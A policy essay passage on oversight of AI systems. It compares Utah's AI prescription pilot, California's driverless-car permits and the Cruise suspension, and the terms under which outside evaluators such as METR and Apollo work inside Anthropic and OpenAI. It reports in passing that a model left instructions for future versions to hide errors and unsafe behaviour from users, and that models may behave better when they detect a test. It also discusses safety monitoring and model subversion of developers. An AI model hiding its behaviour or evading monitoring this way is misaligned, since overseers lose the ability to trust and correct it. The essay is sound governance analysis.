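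Part of the reason is that fatal crashes are rare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for clean records, a company's cars would have to drive well over 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they were no worse than average. A regulator cannot wait for that much test driving, so it has to rely on more common events, such as minor crashes and near misses, and on the company's explanation of how the system works.

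Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report within ten days any crash that causes injury or damage. They have also had to file a yearly count of *disengagements*, times when the self-driving system fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Newspapers have often treated miles driven per disengagement as a score for ranking companies.

It is a poor score, partly because the company decides whether a takeover was necessary for safety or merely cautious. The company can also improve the figure by driving on wide, quiet roads, much as the refund agent could improve its record by handing awkward customers to a colleague. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will look worse than one that tells them to wait, even though its test may be safer. The requirement applied only to testing, so miles driven under a deployment permit were not counted, and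 the public lost this measure just as the cars gained wider permission.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the yearly count with more frequent reports on specific events, including system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and block the road. These events would be harder to explain away than a driver's decision to take over, since a car's sensors record how sharply it braked and other people can see a car blocking a junction. The company would still collect and submit the data.

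### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, had passed through all of these stages by August 2023, when the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Within days of that vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve the number of cars it had on the road.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

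Cruise met DMV officials the next day. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the complete video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver.

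Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also reported that staff had not described the dragging aloud. Even by the firm's account, the regulator's understanding of a serious injury depended on a video call with the company. In 2024, Cruise also admitted to US prosecutors that it had given the federal road safety agency a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

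The suspension worked as a demotion, although it took three weeks. The DMV could act on one dangerous manoeuvre and Cruise's misleading account of it. It didn't need to prove that Cruise's crash rate was too high, which might have taken years. A rule against withholding information is useful because a company can't defend itself against it by pointing to a good average safety record.

The regulator was also lucky that the crash happened on a city street, in front of witnesses, and involved the police, the fire department and a second agency that had seen more of the evidence. Utah is unlikely to have the same luck. When an AI system wrongly renews a blood-pressure drug, the patient may only feel faint at home. No one else sees the system make the decision, and if the patient falls, the doctor who treats them may not ask who renewed the prescription.

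### Who controlled each stage

| Stage | Doctronic in Utah | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and threshold | The company proposed the measures and the state approved them. The agreement sets case counts but no pass mark for agreement. | The DMV wrote the rules. The company certified that its own tests were good enough. |
| Recording | The company's system logs each case. Patients can complain to the state. | The company's cars record the data. Police, witnesses and other agencies see many of the crashes. |
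| Scoring | The company's physicians. The state has since begun a third-party evaluation. | The company decides which takeovers count as disengagements. |
| Reporting and decision | The company reports monthly. The state office decides on each change of phase. | The company applies when it is ready. The DMV decides, as does the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services. |

On paper, Utah's programme measures performance better, because a physician checks every case in the first phase, whereas California never had anyone review each mile. But companies in California had less control than those in Utah over what outsiders could find out, and in the Cruise case that mattered more than the scores. Utah also has a firmer schedule for widening permissions, but it has not yet had to reverse an expansion.

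### Legal authority, independence and resources

Both states can keep checking a system after giving it more authority, without passing a new law. Utah's statute requires the office to audit companies while their agreements are in force, according to the office's FAQ. The office can end an agreement at any time for any reason, and it reports to the legislature every year. It used its powers to change the 250-case rule and the drug list partway through the pilot. California's DMV could suspend Cruise under rules that had been in place for years.

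Federal law is another source of authority, but so far it has not been used. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements, and raised the question of whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed FDA review. If the FDA stays out, the state office is the only public body with a duty to examine the results.

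Requiring audits doesn't provide independent auditors or the money to pay them. The Utah office relies on outside clinicians to vet proposals, and in its reply to the licensing board it asked for help finding more specialists. A thorough second review of a few hundred renewals would take physicians many hours, on top of the company's own reviews. If the state can't pay for that, it will check Doctronic's figures mainly by reading Doctronic's reports. In October, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a partnership with third-party evaluators, and new proposals will go through evaluators that the office has approved. Approving evaluators is a weaker safeguard than assigning them, because companies can still choose among those approved, as the plants in Gujarat could choose among certified auditors.

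The state could also gather some evidence without Doctronic's help. Pharmacists can already identify AI renewals, so pharmacies could send the office their own list each month. The office could compare the number of renewals on the list with Doctronic's total, draw cases from the list for a second review, and ask after 90 days whether those patients had gone to hospital. Doctronic would then have no say over which cases the reviewers saw, and the state would have a first measure of what happened to the patients.

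## Outside evaluators at AI companies: selection, payment, access and publication

In Utah and California, a public body can refuse to expand what an AI system may do. A company developing a new AI model usually makes the equivalent decisions itself: whether to continue training the model, let staff run it with tools on the company's network, and release it. The company is both vendor and operator, and its employees have produced most of the evidence for these decisions.

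Outside evaluators mostly got access to a model shortly before its launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams have used their own methods to test early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests covered areas including deception, cyberattacks and long tasks done without help.

By that stage, the company has trained the model and may have been using it internally for some time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might miss this, particularly if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception,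 argued that outsiders might soon struggle to verify companies' claims that they can keep control of their models unless they are given deeper access.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic published its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November.

### Anthropic's three levels

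Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six team members have company computers, office space and the same standard of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

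According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the question is important enough. The METR team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

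METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

Two METR reviews from earlier in 2026 show where that right could fall short. For its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR received Anthropic's full report and judged the redactions against four criteria. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no specific redactions to judge, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects and didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Evidence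 left out of a report doesn't need to be redacted, so an evaluator's right to comment should cover omissions as well.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels for outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the other two. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

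SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's policy is to control the analysis and wording of its public reports, so Anthropic shouldn't be able to rewrite a critical review, but it could still refuse to let SecureBio publish it. If Anthropic approved only the favourable reviews, readers would see a selective record, as they do on a leaderboard that shows only a company's best scores.

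Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review. SecureBio therefore stands to gain from a decision by the company it is evaluating. Expanding an evaluator's access and rights in stages may be a sensible way to build trust, but Anthropic could reduce the pressure on SecureBio by stating beforehand what SecureBio must do to qualify, such as protecting confidential information and meeting deadlines.

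### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gives its evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Each of the four organisations has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
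- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- **Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's own safety tests after training are good enough.
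- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. It will also publish some of what it learns.

Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Most of the other work concerns the model or the tests rather than release decisions.

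Goodfire's task is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

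Apollo's terms illustrate OpenAI's limits. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can see relevant code and training records and can question versions of the model from different points in training, but its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

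That last promise would be hard to enforce, because unfavourable information may also be commercially sensitive. For example, a training record that showed a model learning to hide its mistakes might also reveal how OpenAI designs its rewards. OpenAI could honestly cite trade secrets, and outsiders could not tell whether it also wanted to hide the unfavourable information.

Apollo's right to explain the effect of what is missing protects it better, whatever OpenAI's motive is. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects the conclusion and their ability to check it.

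The terms for staff conversations are stricter. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

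Requiring confirmation has a legitimate purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI learn what someone said and possibly guess who said it. An employee with a serious concern would have to weigh that risk before speaking.

The choice of interviewees could matter even more. Suppose three of the 60 people on a project know about a problem and Apollo interviews ten of the 60. If Apollo picked the ten at random, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the three. If OpenAI picked them and wanted to avoid trouble, the chance could be zero. Apollo could ask to pick some interviewees at random from a staff list, and report how many of them OpenAI refused.

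### Two investigations in one summer

OpenAI had already tried two forms of embedded evaluation that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

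METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

In the other investigation, two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The monitoring summary gives no such assurance, although it involved the same company and the same two evaluators.

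One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, limit METR's future access or stop letting METR use its models for free. The redaction statement is a fairly good response to the first concern, if readers trust METR. It can't resolve the other two, because an evaluator that fears losing access might soften its report before the company redacts anything.

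OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished METR in this way so far. METR published its criticism of the monitoring system on 22 October, and OpenAI announced further work with METR less than four weeks later. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to work with outside evaluators at the time, so it might behave differently when fewer people are watching.

### Control over the evaluations

The table compares the main terms. In every case, the company chose the evaluator.

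| Evaluation | Who pays the evaluator | What it can see | Who may withhold information, and why | May it tell readers that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal tools and staff, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but not architecture, customer data or privileged information | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Yes, and whether it agrees with the removal |
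| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear; SecureBio asks some companies to cover costs | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, which must approve publication | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Records, code and model versions for agreed questions; authorised staff | OpenAI, for technical reasons, security or intellectual property | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | METR's donors | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI, under agreed limits on access | Unclear |
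| METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI | METR's donors; unclear for Redwood | Code, documents and some technical staff, on site | OpenAI, which could redact sensitive information | No |

A company that invites its evaluators also has some control over timing, which it can use to avoid an evaluation during an awkward period. To get around this, METR plans to periodically repeat the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, whether or not a company is about to release a model. In that exercise, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The companies still had some control over the public report, because they approved which of their unpublished facts could appear.

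### What a finding can change

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a rule under which an outside evaluator's finding would by itself stop training, restrict internal use or delay a release. By the strict definition, these evaluators therefore provide evidence for a gate but don't operate one. For example, if Apollo concluded that OpenAI's training had encouraged subversion, OpenAI would still decide how to respond.

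Outside evaluators' findings can still influence a company. A critical report may alarm customers or regulators, and employees who want to delay a release can cite it. These effects depend on publication, which is why so much of the negotiation has been about redactions. They also take time. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, and OpenAI may have made several decisions about the models Apollo is studying before the final report appears.

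Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't refuse its examiners, who work for an authority that can order it to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

A company could give evaluators more influence, without giving them control, by adopting the rule suggested earlier for a trial's monitoring committee. Under that rule, a serious finding suspends a permission until a named senior person overrules the finding in writing. A model might then stop using tools inside the company while someone considered the evidence, and the person who let it resume would have to give reasons.

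The company could also treat any claim the evaluator couldn't check as unproven. For example, if OpenAI withheld the logs Apollo needed to determine whether a model had attempted subversion during internal use, OpenAI would not widen that model's permissions. OpenAI could still withhold whatever it wanted, but the model would gain permissions more slowly. At present, withholding the logs has little consequence beyond a sentence in Apollo's report.

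Both rules would make an evaluator's mistakes more serious. An embedded evaluator could misread an unfamiliar log and block a sound model, much as Sion and April's gate blocked correct programs. The company would need a quick way to dispute a finding, preferably with a second evaluator deciding the dispute.

### Why companies want limits

Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. The companies also worry that evaluators could carry information to rivals. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a careless METR employee could do a lot of damage.

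METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality meant to limit this risk. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR's *Updates* records that it disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later searched METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

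These concerns justify some of the companies' rules better than others. Making evaluators use company computers on company premises protects secrets without changing what the evaluators conclude. Requiring company approval of the whole report also protects secrets, but it lets the company suppress criticism. Anthropic's redaction categories, which it has to set before it knows what METR will find, are a reasonable compromise.

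The harder cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and important for judging the risk. A source told Reuters that such facts lead to disputes and redactions. Architecture is an example. A change in architecture could move more of a model's reasoning into a form that people can't read, and an evaluator who can't see the architecture may not know how much is hidden.

Companies also want evaluators who understand the technology. Anthropic's requirements include knowing how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Such people are scarce, and METR competes with AI companies to hire them, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. Even specialists are working with a young science, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about both the state of that science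 and the evaluators' independence.

The shortage explains why the same few evaluators keep appearing, but it doesn't mean the company has to choose among them. A regulator, or a fund with expert advisers, could pick from the same short list.

### The dispute over access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms fell well short of this. She said that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find what they have overlooked.

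OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that OpenAI was giving access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

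Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different uses of the access. To learn whether training rewarded deception, Apollo needs the training records far more than Slack. But if someone at OpenAI noticed a problem and a manager decided to ignore it, the evidence would probably be in messages and conversations. The November terms are therefore better suited to judging models than to judging OpenAI's decisions about them.

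Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators, but he concluded that it didn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which were less demanding than Altman's pledge.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

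About six weeks before OpenAI announced these terms, it dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.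 He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI rejected their account. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three AI safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their open letter. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

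OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain internal systems to an evaluator may easily share more than a policy allows, especially if the policy predates that kind of work. The company could then enforce the policy in good faith or use it as a pretext against someone it already found troublesome.

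Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but in November it signed new agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The effect on the remaining staff may matter more. The three dismissed employees wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong have good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. Written rules would help. Under Anthropic's terms, employees know which few subjects are off limits and that they may discuss the rest.

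METR has proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff privately. Private interviews would protect employees better than OpenAI's rules for Apollo, but they would make it harder for a company to trace a real leak.

### Who pays METR

METR's independence is especially important because it works with both companies and has the widest access at Anthropic. It is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, several funds that specialise in charitable giving, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

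METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of leading AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. But METR discloses that it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or do less research.

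METR falls between 2 and the top score of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for financial independence. Donors fund METR, but the AI companies choose it as an evaluator and can stop inviting it. SecureBio is closer to 2 when it asks a company to cover its costs, although it discloses this funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

Some of METR's donors are known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI, and a company might complain that they want to hear about dangers. Such a bias would threaten a gate less than pressure from a vendor, because these donors gain nothing when a system is wrongly promoted, but it could still lead to too many false alarms. METR's best defence is to publish its methods and as much evidence as the companies allow, so that people who disagree can check its reasoning.

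### Other ways to pay, and common standards

Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed common fund, individual companies would no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. But the fund wouldn't give evaluators a right of access. If OpenAI paid its share and then refused to let an evaluator see a training run, the fund could only publicize the refusal.

Governments could also pay evaluators, and they already support METR in a small way through the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office contract. Unlike a charity, a government can make access compulsory. But public funding has its own conflicts, as in Utah, where one office had to both protect patients and encourage innovation. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that holds back its most successful company.

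Common standards could make it harder for a company to insist on weak terms, because it couldn't switch to a less demanding evaluator if they all required the same minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that METR helped develop. It sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. AEF-1 is voluntary, though, so a new consultancy eager for business could ignore it.

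Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, in January 2026. The institute has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor has deeper access and takes less on trust. Labels like these would help readers tell evaluations apart, because "independent" is now used for both a three-week visit under escort and a permanent desk in the company's office.

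*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what companies should disclose when they report tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. A company can follow the standard fully while running every test itself, but the disclosures would still give an outside evaluator more to check. The required explanation of how results affected a decision would also show whether the company had made that decision conditional on the results at all.

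### The accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that picks a friendly auditor, or ignores a critical one, faces only political consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the accord when they announced their programmes, so it did have some effect.

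California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish information about their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The second exception could matter because so few evaluators are available.

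Two California bills from 2025 addressed the auditors themselves. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could have revoked a body's designation if it lost its independence from the industry. But developers could still have chosen among the designated bodies, and the legal protection would have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient one.

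The other bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register would make it easier to spot an auditor who approves everything. It wouldn't change who hires the auditor, and an honest auditor with too little access could follow every rule and still miss problems.

A lawsuit can give outsiders access that no evaluator has negotiated. The week OpenAI announced its four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, including the Slack conversations that its evaluators can't read, and can penalise it for refusing. But that usually takes months or years and starts only after something has gone wrong.
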